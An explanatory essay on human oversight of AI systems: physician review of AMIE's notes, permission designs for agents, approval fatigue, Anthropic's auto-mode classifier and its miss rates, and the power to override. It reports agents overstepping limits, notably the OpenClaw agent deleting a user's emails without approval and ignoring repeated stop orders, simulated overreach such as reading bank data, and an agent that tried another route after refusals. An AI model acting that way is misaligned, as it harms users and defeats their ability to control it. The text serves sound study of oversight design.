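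### A physician reviews AMIE's notes

Unlike a message drafter, Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) also interviews the patient. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) tested a version called guardrailed AMIE, or g-AMIE, which may take a patient's history but may not give individual medical advice. It leaves any diagnosis or recommendation to a physician, who reviews the case later, when it suits her.

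The system runs on Gemini 2.0 Flash and divides the work among three agents. The first talks to the patient by text. It gathers a history, forms a provisional list of diagnoses and asks questions to distinguish between them, then summarises what it has learned and invites corrections. The second agent checks every response before the patient sees it and rewrites any that contain medical advice, making up to three attempts per turn. The third writes the note for the physician and a draft message to the patient.

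The note follows a standard medical format called SOAP:

- **Subjective:** what the patient reports.
- **Objective:** measurements, examination findings and test results.
- **Assessment:** the likely diagnoses, with reasons.
- **Plan:** tests, treatment, referrals and follow-up.

The physician reviews it in an interface that Vedadi and colleagues call the clinician cockpit, which they designed with ten practising physicians. The conversation transcript is on the left, the note in the middle, and the draft message on the right. She can edit every section of the note and the message, but not the transcript. She then either signs off on the message or asks for a follow-up consultation with the patient.

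The experiment used 60 scenarios played by trained actors. Only half involved conditions that British guidance expects physician assistants to handle independently. Each actor played the same scenario three times, once with g-AMIE, once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant, and once with an early-career primary care physician. The human clinicians had to follow the same rule against giving advice and write the same kind of note. Twenty physicians with more experience then reviewed the cases without knowing who had taken the history. Another 19 physicians rated the results.

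| | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conversations without individual medical advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Important warning symptoms covered | 64.2% | 51.7% | 40.0% |
| Correct diagnosis listed first | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Draft message accepted, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Edits improved diagnostic quality | 6.7% | 16.7% | 20.0% |

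The reviewing physicians spent about 40% less time per case than a physician needs for a full consultation by text. But the time for full consultations comes from an earlier study, and most physicians talk faster than they type. In the new experiment, g-AMIE's cases took slightly longer to review than the human clinicians' cases, probably because its notes were longer. The 40% estimate also leaves out any follow-up consultations that the reviewers requested.

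The human clinicians had no training in this unusual way of working, which puts g-AMIE's lead in some doubt. Physicians in particular learn to link their questions to a diagnosis, and may have found it unnatural to withhold one. Google's parent company, Alphabet, also funded the study.

As the last row of the table shows, the physicians' edits improved the diagnostic quality of g-AMIE's notes in only 4 of 60 scenarios. They made no difference in 43 and made the notes worse in 13, so they failed to help in 93.3% of scenarios and did harm in 21.7%. If edits were as likely to help as to harm, a split at least as uneven as 13 to 4 would happen by chance about one time in twenty.

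Part of the explanation may be regression towards the mean, as Vedadi and colleagues suggest. Edits are more likely to worsen a very good draft than a weak one, which would also explain why they helped the human clinicians' notes more often. The reviewers and the raters may also have wanted different things. Reviewers often shortened g-AMIE's notes, for example by deleting its reasons for the list of diagnoses, and the raters may have wanted that detail. The reviewers also had no training with the interface and could not ask the patient a quick question. In interviews, they asked for more flexible ways to do so.

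These explanations make the result reflect less badly on the physicians, but they are not evidence that the review improved the diagnoses. The raters also judged that the reviewer had failed to edit the patient message appropriately in 43.3% of g-AMIE's cases.

### When the drafter is better than the reviewer

The first section counted only the errors that a reviewer catches, but she can also spoil a sound draft. If *e* is again the share of drafts with an error and *c* the share of those that she fixes, and *h* is the share of sound drafts into which she introduces an error, review changes the share of correct results by

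*e* × *c* − (1 − *e*) × *h*

This is positive only if *c*/*h* is greater than (1 − *e*)/*e*. If the drafter is wrong in 18% of cases, roughly g-AMIE's rate for the first diagnosis, the reviewer has to be about 4.6 times as likely to fix a bad draft as to spoil a good one. If the drafter is wrong in 2% of cases, the reviewer has to be 49 times as likely. At that error rate, a reviewer who catches a third of the errors, as in Biro's study, would do more harm than good if she spoiled more than about one sound draft in 150.

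So as drafts improve, the same reviewer adds less, and eventually her edits make drafts worse on average. Her *c* may also fall if she becomes less vigilant. A similar problem arises in diagnosis, where the best order of opinions depends on who tends to be right. Here, though, the reviewer's opinion always prevails because she signs the draft.

Some errors are more harmful than others, but the formula treats them all as equal. Swapping the second and third diagnoses on a list may change nothing for the patient, while failing to send someone with a blood clot to hospital could kill them. A review that slightly lowers average quality can still be worthwhile if it removes the most dangerous errors. The AMIE study, with 60 scenarios, was too small to show whether this review removed them.

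The results suggest where physicians can contribute. They often added urgent tests or moved the patient to a higher level of care, whether the draft came from g-AMIE or a human clinician. In a case that Vedadi and colleagues use to illustrate the interface, g-AMIE's note did not mention that the patient might need to be in hospital. Physicians' edits also improved the follow-up plans, but generally worsened the recommendations for tests and investigations, where g-AMIE was already strong.

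Physicians also consistently corrected invented details, according to a qualitative analysis by Vedadi and colleagues. These details appeared in g-AMIE's notes at a rate of 12.5%, similar to the rate of misremembered details in the human clinicians' notes (14.3% and 21%). In one of its more serious mistakes, g-AMIE left the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen out of the note and therefore rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. A reviewer can find such an omission by comparing the note with the transcript beside it. The transcript is much less help when g-AMIE never asked about a symptom, and g-AMIE covered only 64.2% of the warning symptoms on the examiners' lists. Even a good clinician would not ask about all of them, but the reviewer needs to decide whether an unasked question matters enough to contact the patient.

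Designers could respond by giving the reviewer a narrower job: checking the facts against the transcript, deciding how urgent the case is, and adding what she knows about the patient or the local hospital. The interface could also prompt her for a reason before she changes a diagnosis, or show her how the change would likely affect the plan. Vedadi and colleagues let reviewers edit freely and did not compare this with a narrower role, so it is unknown whether one would prevent the harmful edits.

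Accountability is another reason to have a physician sign the draft. Medical regulation generally requires a licensed professional to remain responsible for decisions that affect patients' safety, and a patient who suspects a mistake needs someone who can explain the decision and correct it. But a signature doesn't make the draft safer by itself. A hospital that gives the physician a minute per case and then blames her for the errors she misses has made her responsible without giving her enough time to check the drafts properly.

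### One hundred real patients

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE with real patients instead of actors following a script. In the study, 100 adults chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment at a primary care clinic in Boston. This version was allowed to tell patients about possible diagnoses, which it presented as topics to discuss with their doctor.

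A physician watched every conversation live through a shared screen. She had to stop the conversation if there was an immediate concern about harm to the patient or others, if it caused significant emotional distress, if she saw potential for clinical harm, or if the patient asked. Afterwards she talked to the patient and corrected any errors. The clinic's doctor later received the transcript and a summary.

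The supervisors did not stop any of the 100 conversations, but they made remarks to patients on three occasions. Once they asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, once they explained when to seek emergency care, and once they corrected AMIE's claim that a past operation was still to come. Two of the three remarks concerned urgency, a topic on which physicians also often added to g-AMIE's notes.

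AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of the 98 cases analysed, and its first choice was right in 56%. Blinded raters found no significant difference in overall diagnostic quality between AMIE and the clinic's doctors, but they rated the doctors' plans as more practical and cost-effective. The doctors had an advantage because they could examine the patients, read their records and see the information AMIE had gathered.

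Zero stops in 100 conversations is encouraging, but the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, the upper limit at 95% confidence. At that rate, about 43 of the clinic's 1,452 urgent care visits during the study would have required a stop. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 conversations without a stop.

The 3% limit applies only to patients like those in the study, which excluded pregnant patients, those with mental health complaints and those the clinic's staff had judged to need emergency care. Participants also needed a computer, and they knew that a physician was watching, which may have affected what they typed. Supervisors also had to recognise a danger before they could stop a conversation. If they noticed only half of the conversations that met the criteria, the upper limit would be about 6%. Brodeur and colleagues could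 have estimated the share that supervisors noticed by having a second physician review the transcripts for missed stops.

Live supervision also occupies a physician for the whole conversation, so it suits a first trial better than routine care. The later check by the clinic's doctor takes less physician time but is less dependable. In 16 of the 60 surveys they completed, doctors reported that they had not had a chance to look at AMIE's transcript or summary before seeing the patient.

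## Approving an agent's actions

A doctor who signs a draft reply can read the whole text first. When an agent asks for permission to act, she sees only a request, and the effects of the action may depend on details the request leaves out. For example, the agent that searched 300 patients' records might ask, "Send the 40 letters in the outbox?" Even if the prompt is accurate, whether she should agree depends on which patients the agent picked and what it wrote to them. She must either open all 40 letters, which puts her back to reviewing drafts, or authorise something she has not seen.

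An agent's earlier steps can make a harmless-looking request harmful. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, describe a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor as a recipient and the file name is unremarkable, but sending the file breaks the user's instruction. It can be just as hard to tell what a command will do. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, point out that a prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

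Most approval prompts also offer only two answers, such as "allow" and "refuse". The doctor can rewrite a clumsy sentence in a draft, but neither answer lets her take one patient off a mailing list.

### Prompts, standing rules and automated review

Designers have three main ways of handling permission:

- **Per-action approval:** The agent shows an approval prompt before every action.
- **Standing rules:** Each rule allows a kind of action, forbids it or makes the agent ask.
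- **Automated review:** A model checks each proposed action, lets through those it considers safe, and blocks the rest or passes them to the person.

Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, surveyed 21 proposed permission systems and tested five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. The commercial agents tended towards one of two extremes, either prompting users frequently or relying on automated review that users could barely inspect or adjust. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode required approval for every action that a permission covered, and Michael and Roesner found no way to grant it in advance. In ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a remote browser, they found no way to set permissions for the browser. Over half of the proposed systems were designed to reduce users' effort, for example by letting them write rules in ordinary language or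 by predicting the rules from the request. But few of them let users revise the rules later, which the commercial agents allowed.

A product can also adjust its controls to the risk of each action. OpenAI built its browsing agent Operator to ask for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, to require active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and to decline some high-risk tasks. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority recommends human approval for high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and any action the user has marked as needing permission.

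### Yan's experiment

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) compared the three designs with 113 participants in the United States who did not work in software. Each participant supervised a simulated assistant through the same 18 actions, which covered a morning of email and calendar tasks, an afternoon trip to the airport, and an evening of loose ends. The tasks required 11 of the actions, and the other seven were overreach, such as reading the user's bank transactions to help with a travel budget.

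- **Per-action approval (34 people):** Participants decided on all 18 actions.
- **Automated review (44 people):** A Claude model had assessed every action beforehand. It allowed eight and passed ten to the participant, including all seven overreach actions.
- **Standing rules (35 people):** Before the day began, participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five actions outside these categories ran automatically.

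| | Per-action approval | Automated review | Standing rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on permissions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After adjustment, standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than per-action approval (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than automated review (3.2 to 25.8). Only the first difference remained significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Completion of the required actions stayed high in all three conditions, so the per-action group's higher blocking rate was not the result of refusing everything.

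Standing rules cut the number of prompts by about 40% compared with per-action approval. But they saved only about 13 seconds after counting the time spent writing the rules, and that saving could be due to chance. The saving might grow over weeks of use, because people write the rules only once.

### Why the standing rules protected less

Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. An "ask" rule decides nothing in advance, because it sends every action it covers back to the user. The 35 participants with standing rules faced 245 overreach actions between them, seven each:

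| Rule that applied | Overreach actions | Ran | Blocked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Allow | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Never | 31 | 0 | 31 |
| Ask | 199 | 133 | 66 |
| Total | 245 | 148 | 97 |

Users had therefore personally approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that ran.

The popularity of "ask" can't fully explain why standing rules blocked less overreach than per-action approval, because per-action approval amounts to an "ask" rule for everything. People with standing rules also approved 67% of the overreach they were asked about, compared with 40% under per-action approval and 46% under automated review. If they had approved only 40%, about 95 overreach actions would have run instead of 148, and standing rules would have blocked 61% of overreach, slightly more than per-action approval did.

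The higher approval rate held for every one of the seven actions:

| Overreach action | Per-action approval | Automated review | Standing rules, if asked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
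| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |

Nearly everyone approved the call to the airport, which suggests that most users would welcome it even though they had not asked for it. Excluding this call barely changes the pattern, with approval rates becoming 32%, 40% and 61%.

Some of the gap in approval rates exists because people with a "never" rule for private information did not see the prompt about reading messages, which left a more permissive group to answer it. But this selection can't explain the overall result, which counts everyone, including people with "allow" and "never" rules. The assistant read private messages for 19 of 35 people with standing rules (54%) and 12 of 34 people with per-action approval (35%).

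It is unclear from Yan's data why people with standing rules were more willing to approve. Writing rules may have made them feel protected and led them to see a prompt as a sign that the system was working rather than as a warning. Before the task, participants had said that the assistant should never take certain overreach actions. In 56 cases, an "ask" rule led to a prompt for one of these actions, and participants approved it in 24 of them. Fatigue is an unlikely cause, because the people who answered the most prompts approved the least overreach. Participants also reported feeling highly in control under all three designs, so their sense of control was a poor guide to how well the system protected them.

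The session simulated a single day, took about 11 minutes and put nobody's real money or data at risk. People might refuse more when the bank account is their own, or grow careless after a month. The three designs also differed in several ways, including when people made decisions and how much each decision covered, so Yan can't say which feature made the difference. Late in recruitment, Yan assigned new participants only to the standing-rules condition, but the gap between standing rules and per-action approval is even larger in the original randomised sample, at 25 points.

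The four categories may have been too broad for people to commit to. A "never" rule for spending would have blocked the airport ride the user had requested, while an "allow" rule would have let the assistant buy the lounge pass. With narrower rules, such as a spending limit, people might settle more decisions in advance. But breadth wasn't the only obstacle. Both actions involving private information were overreach, so a "never" rule there would have done no harm, yet 23 of 35 people chose "ask". They could not know what would come up that day, so "ask" was a reasonable choice at the time.

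In real use, standing rules may protect even less, because software has to work out which rule applies to each action. The experiment avoided this problem by fixing the categories beforehand. Yan separately built a classifier that sorts software tools by their likely consequences and simulated "never" rules for each type of action. The classifier failed to stop 14% of the tools that the rules should have blocked.

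### Approval fatigue and uninformative prompts

Per-action approval did best over 18 actions, but someone who works with an agent all day may see hundreds of requests. Approval fatigue is the tendency to stop paying attention to requests after approving many similar ones. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of approval requests. This figure doesn't prove fatigue, since a perfectly attentive user would also accept 93% of requests if 93% were harmless. The share of harmful requests that users accept would be a more useful measure, but Anthropic does not report it.

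In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% skim them, and 21% approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeats the purpose of working faster.

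To some extent, developers also give more attention to the requests that warrant it. In the same survey, 77% said they look more closely at requests to write or delete files or to gain higher privileges, and 64% do so when a request is unexpected. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) also said they adjusted their oversight to the stakes and the time available, although some approved commands without examining them. These are self-reports, and they are not always consistent. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 70% said they pay close attention to permissions, but only 48% said they read the requests carefully.

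Most data on how reviewers' behaviour changes over time come from code review, which is closer to reviewing a draft than to approving an action. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia et al., 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code submitted by AI agents. Their approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of their reviews to 36.8% in the second. Comments on particular lines fell by 22% from the first tenth of their reviews to the last. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

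Yu and colleagues consider habituation the most likely explanation, partly because a reviewer whose trust had grown for good reasons should still inspect the code as thoroughly as before. But the number of comments is a doubtful measure of how thoroughly reviewers inspect code. If the agents' code improved during 2025, as it may well have, reviewers would have found less to comment on even if they read every line. Yu and colleagues didn't measure code quality directly, and they acknowledge that they can't establish the cause.

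Attention is also of limited use if the prompt contains too little information. Zhong and colleagues analysed 290 public reports of coding agents damaging, losing or leaking files, or of flaws that could lead to this. The user's review played a part in 105:

- In 80, the user had let the agent act without prompts, a setting known as "YOLO mode".
- In 31, the prompt did not give the user enough information to judge the action. Some reports involved both problems.

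For example, when asked to replace one word in a file, OpenAI's coding agent Codex requested permission to run a long script with several commands and error checks. A user would have to understand the script to know that it did only what she had asked.

Zhong and colleagues argue that too many uninformative prompts lead people to switch them off. This is plausible, but public reports overrepresent spectacular failures and leave out sessions where nothing went wrong. The count therefore can't show how much riskier it is to work without prompts, or how many of the 80 users would have refused the damaging action if the agent had asked.

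### Anthropic's auto mode

Auto mode is Anthropic's attempt to replace most approval prompts in Claude Code with automated review. It sorts actions by how much damage they could do. The agent can read and search files without review. It can also edit files inside the project without review, because the user can undo those edits with version control. Most other actions, including shell commands and changes outside the project, go to a classifier running on a Claude model.

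The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter gives a yes-or-no answer and errs on the side of blocking. If it flags an action, the model evaluates the same evidence again with explicit reasoning. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to a bad decision.

When the system blocks an action, it gives the agent the reason and tells it to look for a safer approach without working around the block. The system stops and prompts the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. The user therefore sees few of the doubtful cases, unlike participants in Yan's automated-review condition, who decided on all of them.

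Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real actions from its own employees' sessions. The fast filter alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and adding the second stage reduced this to 0.4%. But the second stage also let more dangerous actions through, raising the miss rate on 52 real cases of overreach from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the full system's true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

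In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user might ask an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the classifier would treat this as consent to overwrite the project's history. The request would also be ambiguous to a human reviewer other than the user who made it.

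Anthropic presents auto mode as an improvement for people who would otherwise turn off all checks. It concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully, and it advises against replacing careful review of high-stakes infrastructure with it. Yan's participants approved about 40% of overreach even when prompted for every action, so careful review may be rarer than people assume. The two figures don't show whether people or the classifier do better, because an unrequested insurance purchase is much milder than the actions in Anthropic's test.

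### When asking more can protect less

If attention is limited, a prompt about a harmless action uses attention that a later, dangerous action may need. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models this effect in a simple simulation, which assumes a pattern of fatigue rather than measuring it in human reviewers.

In the model, an automated guard gives each action a risk score and asks the reviewer about any action above a threshold. The reviewer makes no mistakes until she reaches her capacity, *C*. After that, her reliability falls by two percentage points with each request, down to a minimum of 20%. If *n* is the number of requests so far, her reliability beyond capacity is

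1 − 0.02 × (*n* − *C*)

With a capacity of 25, she catches a dangerous action 100% of the time at the 25th request, 60% at the 45th and 20% from the 65th onwards.

Turan ran the model on 125 agent actions, chosen to be hard to judge, of which 83 counted as dangerous. A low threshold sends more of the dangerous actions to the reviewer but tires her sooner. A high threshold keeps her fresh but lets more danger past the guard. The safest setting lies in between:

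| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to ask about | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the system asks about everything |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 requests | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 requests | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 requests | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Asking about everything comes out worse because the model assumes fatigue, as Turan acknowledges. The levels in the table depend on the unusually difficult actions and on a guard that was bad at telling them apart. Even the safest setting for a reviewer with a capacity of 25 means asking her about 80 of the 125 actions, far more than she can handle well. The model also gives her no breaks to recover. Yan's result is compatible with the model, since 18 prompts would not exhaust a reviewer with that capacity.

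The basic argument does not depend on Turan's particular curve. Suppose a filter passes a share *f* of dangerous actions to the person, who catches a share *c*₁ of them when prompts are rare. If the system asks about everything, she sees all the dangerous actions but catches only a smaller share, *c*₀. Asking selectively protects more when

*f* × *c*₁ > *c*₀

A filter that finds 83% of dangerous actions, the rate Anthropic reports for overreach, would be worth using if constant prompting lowered the user's catch rate from 60% to below about 50%. If the rate fell less than that, the dangerous actions the filter missed would outweigh the benefit. Choosing between the two designs would require measuring how the catch rate changes as real people answer more prompts, which Turan's model only assumes.

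Organisations could also increase the attention available for reviewing agents' actions. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes breaks, shifts and task rotation for people who oversee agents. Yu and colleagues suggest a second check when one reviewer has approved many submissions in a row. Neither proposal has been tested in a trial, and both suit a company with several reviewers better than a person using an agent alone.

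### Prompts that show consequences

Better prompts could make each decision more reliable. Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers judge requests from an agent, half of them unsafe, using one of four interfaces. The conventional prompt briefly described the action. A second version added exact details, such as the file and recipient. The log version also included the user's original instruction and everything the agent had done, in chronological order. The consequence version presented the same information as the log but linked the relevant steps and stated their combined effect, for example that the attachment contained raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The participant still had to judge whether this broke the original instruction.

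| Interface | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conventional prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Consequences | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Organising it by consequence may have helped further. The adjusted rate of unsafe approvals was 7.9 points lower than with the log, but the 95% credible interval ran from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. When the violation depended on a chain of steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each interface. A single sentence may be too short to explain such a chain.

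Decisions also took twice as long with the consequence view as with the conventional prompt. At that rate, 18 decisions would take about ten minutes instead of five, so the consequence view makes most sense for the few actions that need close attention. In real use, far fewer than half of requests would be unsafe, and people might stop reading the statements.

Reviewers might also trust the statements too much. The statements in the experiment were always correct, but the monitor that would have to produce them missed 13 of 120 violations in a separate test. If a statement omitted the important step, a reviewer could feel well informed and still approve something she had forbidden. Hossain and colleagues link each statement to the underlying events so that people can check it, and they recommend testing whether people catch deliberately wrong statements.

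### Making actions reversible

Another remedy is to let the agent act on a provisional copy and ask the user for approval afterwards, when the effects are visible. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that holds back an agent's changes until the user accepts them. After each command, the agent sees which files changed and can return to an earlier state. During the run, the system asks the user for permission only when the agent tries to access files that the user has not yet opened to it, because once the agent has read a password, that cannot be undone.

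In a test of YoloFS, Claude Code worked on 11 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command had a destructive side effect. One command, supposedly for formatting code, also deleted documentation. In 8 of the 11 tasks, the agent noticed the damage and reversed it without help. In the other three, it accepted the changes, but the user could still reject them before they became permanent. On 112 routine tasks, Claude Code needed 0.4 user responses per task with YoloFS and 0.9 without it, and completed almost all of them either way.

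A program rather than people answered the prompts in these tests, so they don't show whether users would have rejected the three harmful changes that the agent classified as normal. The final check is a review of finished work, and users may miss problems in it, as physicians did when they signed off on flawed drafts. But it still gives users more to judge by than approving a command beforehand from its name.

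Provisional changes work for files but not for a letter that has reached a patient. A delay can serve the same purpose for some actions. Yan suggests, but did not test, a short countdown during which the user can cancel a reversible action before it runs. Salerno and colleagues recommend that prompts state whether the user can undo an action and how, so that deleting a file with a backup looks different from deleting the only copy.

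### Approving plans and changing actions

Approving a whole plan replaces many approval requests with one decision, but a plan can be as vague as the user's instruction. Anthropic describes an incident in which a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of development in a code project). The agent tried to delete branches on the remote server, when the user may have meant only the copies on her own computer. A plan with the step "delete old branches" would probably have seemed fine to her. To be worth approving, the plan would have to list the branches and their locations, and the agent would have to ask for approval again if the list changed.

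Confirming parts of an agent's plan along the way limits how far a mistake can spread. Salerno and colleagues cite a study in which 48 participants preferred confirming intermediate steps to confirming only at the end. This preference does not show how much overreach they would catch.

Some platforms also let people change an action before it runs. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, offers "approve", "edit" and "reject" for each action. Amazon's Bedrock Agents can hand a proposed action to the operator, who can alter its details or add missing context. With an option to edit, the doctor could remove three patients from the mailing list and send the other 37 letters. Editing may also make her look at the list more closely, but that is a guess, and some physicians who edited flawed drafts still left the serious error in.

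Refusals need more detail as well. Salerno and colleagues interviewed a developer who had refused several requests from an agent, which then stopped asking and tried another approach. He couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the limits he had tried to set. Salerno and colleagues propose separate answers for "not this action" and "not this approach". A doctor who refuses to let an agent email a patient's record to a colleague probably doesn't want the agent to upload it to a shared folder instead.

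Past decisions could also help users write narrower standing rules. Yan suggests that after a user approves several messages to the same person, the system could offer a rule that allows messages to that person but still requires approval for new recipients. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or a deadline, so a system that learned from them automatically could permanently allow actions that the user had approved carelessly. Yan's version avoids part of this problem because the user has to confirm the rule. The system would be safer still if it showed some of the past actions that the rule would have allowed, including any that the user had refused.

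## The right to override

In the mailing-list example, the doctor could overrule the agent in four ways. She could refuse its request to send the 40 letters, edit the list first, stop the agent partway through, or try to undo what it had sent. People call all four "overriding", but each leaves her in quite a different position.

| Power | When she can use it | What it leaves her with |
| --- | --- | --- |
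| Refusing | Before the action | No letters, although some patients may still need a warning |
| Editing | Before the action | Her own version, including any mistake she missed or added |
| Stopping | During the work | A half-finished job, with some patients informed and others not |
| Undoing | Afterwards | The earlier situation, but only if the action is reversible |

A product can offer any of these without the others, and a strong one can make up for a weak one. For example, a slow stop does little harm if undo is reliable.

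The usual argument for a right to override is that a person who can overrule a system remains in control of it. This is true only if, when the system goes wrong:

1. she notices the problem,
2. she can judge what to do about it,
3. she has time to act,
4. the system enforces her command, and
5. she is free to give the command without penalty.

Even a perfect stop button doesn't guarantee much control, because the failures compound. If each condition holds in 90% of the cases where the earlier ones hold, she prevents 59% of the harm. At 80%, she prevents only 33%. The 90% and 80% rates are invented for illustration.

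### Noticing and judging the problem

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi apply Bainbridge's 1983 finding about automation to AI agents. She pointed out that the more a system does by itself, the less practice its operator gets and the less she knows about the situation when she has to step in. An agent's user also has her own work to do while she supervises. The evidence she needs is spread across plans, tool calls and intermediate results that appear faster than she can read them, and the agent's report may leave out its failures. Experienced developers cope with shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will follow its plan.

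Noticing a problem is of little use if the reviewer then makes the wrong correction. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) reviewed research on people who could overrule predictive algorithms and concluded that their overrides usually made decisions worse. Judges in several parts of the United States often overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, which increased detention rates. Police in London instead trusted live facial recognition too much, judging matches to be correct at three times the true rate. Explanations of the algorithm's reasoning did not reliably help, and in some studies they made people trust wrong recommendations more.

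In one exception, staff who used a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of its errors. Green also argues that evaluating a prediction is harder than making one, which seems too strong a claim for generated text. A doctor can check a dose against the patient's record in seconds. Judging a whole diagnosis is closer to the evaluation Green describes, and on that task physicians' edits to AMIE's notes did more harm than good on average.

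### Having time to act

Suppose an agent sends *r* letters a minute, the doctor takes *t* minutes to notice a problem and decide to stop it, and the system takes another *s* minutes to halt. The number of letters that go out in the meantime is

*r* × (*t* + *s*)

At six letters a minute, if she takes one minute and the system takes another half a minute, nine patients get the wrong letter. Training might shorten *t* a little, but a designer can reduce the sending rate, *r*, much more easily, for example by spacing out the letters.

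In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) distinguish two effects of time pressure. Someone with a few seconds to respond to a warning may not understand it well enough to choose the right action. If the option to override exists for only a split second, she may understand the warning perfectly but be unable to press the button in time. Better explanations could help only with the first problem.

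### An agent that did not stop

In February 2026, Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment, asked an agent called OpenClaw to go through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She told it to take no action until she approved, but it began deleting messages in bulk.

Willison (2026) reproduced Yue's account and a screenshot of the exchange. At 6:00 p.m. she asked the agent what it was doing. At 6:01 she told it not to do that, at 6:02 she told it to stop, and at 6:03 she wrote "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept issuing commands to clear out old mail. Yue couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer hosting it. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an incident database entry with an AI-generated summary, reports the loss of hundreds of emails.

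The same arrangement had worked for Yue on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software condenses earlier parts of a conversation to make room for more. Yue said the agent lost her original instruction during compaction.

This explains why the deletions began, but not why they continued after three orders to stop. The software may have held her messages in a queue until the agent finished, or the model may have received them and carried on. In either case, she was sending text to a model when she needed a control that would halt the program. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-option" for a control that only seems to give its user influence, such as a broken stop button. A chat box that accepts the word "stop" while the agent keeps working is another example.

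Yan concludes that an instruction in ordinary language is not necessarily enforced. Yan built software that applies standing rules through a proxy, a separate program between the agent and its tools. The proxy checks each tool call against the user's rules before passing it on. If several rules apply, it follows the strictest, and if none applies, it asks the user. Compaction can't erase these rules because they are stored outside the conversation. A stop button could work the same way, by making the proxy refuse every further call.

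A proxy can still apply the wrong rule if it misclassifies a tool, as Yan's sometimes did. A general stop avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on classifying tools.

Yue may also have been able to restore the messages she could not stop the agent from removing. One of the agent's commands referred to moving old messages to the trash, and Gmail normally keeps trashed messages for 30 days.

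### Freedom to use the power

A person may be able to override an AI output but avoid doing so because of the consequences for her. Sterz and colleagues suggest that someone who must file a report after every override may let a bad output stand if she doubts she can justify rejecting it. Conflicting duties can have a similar effect. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a hiring manager who is supposed to correct unfairness in an AI system's ranking but whose job is to invite only the candidates who look best.

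Yet Green lists written justifications and a supervisor's approval among the measures worth testing, since they might prevent careless overrides. Having to justify overrides probably discourages good and bad ones alike, so the value of the requirement depends on which kind is more common. An employer could reduce the pressure to accept outputs by also asking for reasons in a random sample of cases where the person accepted them, so that agreeing is no longer a sure way to avoid paperwork.

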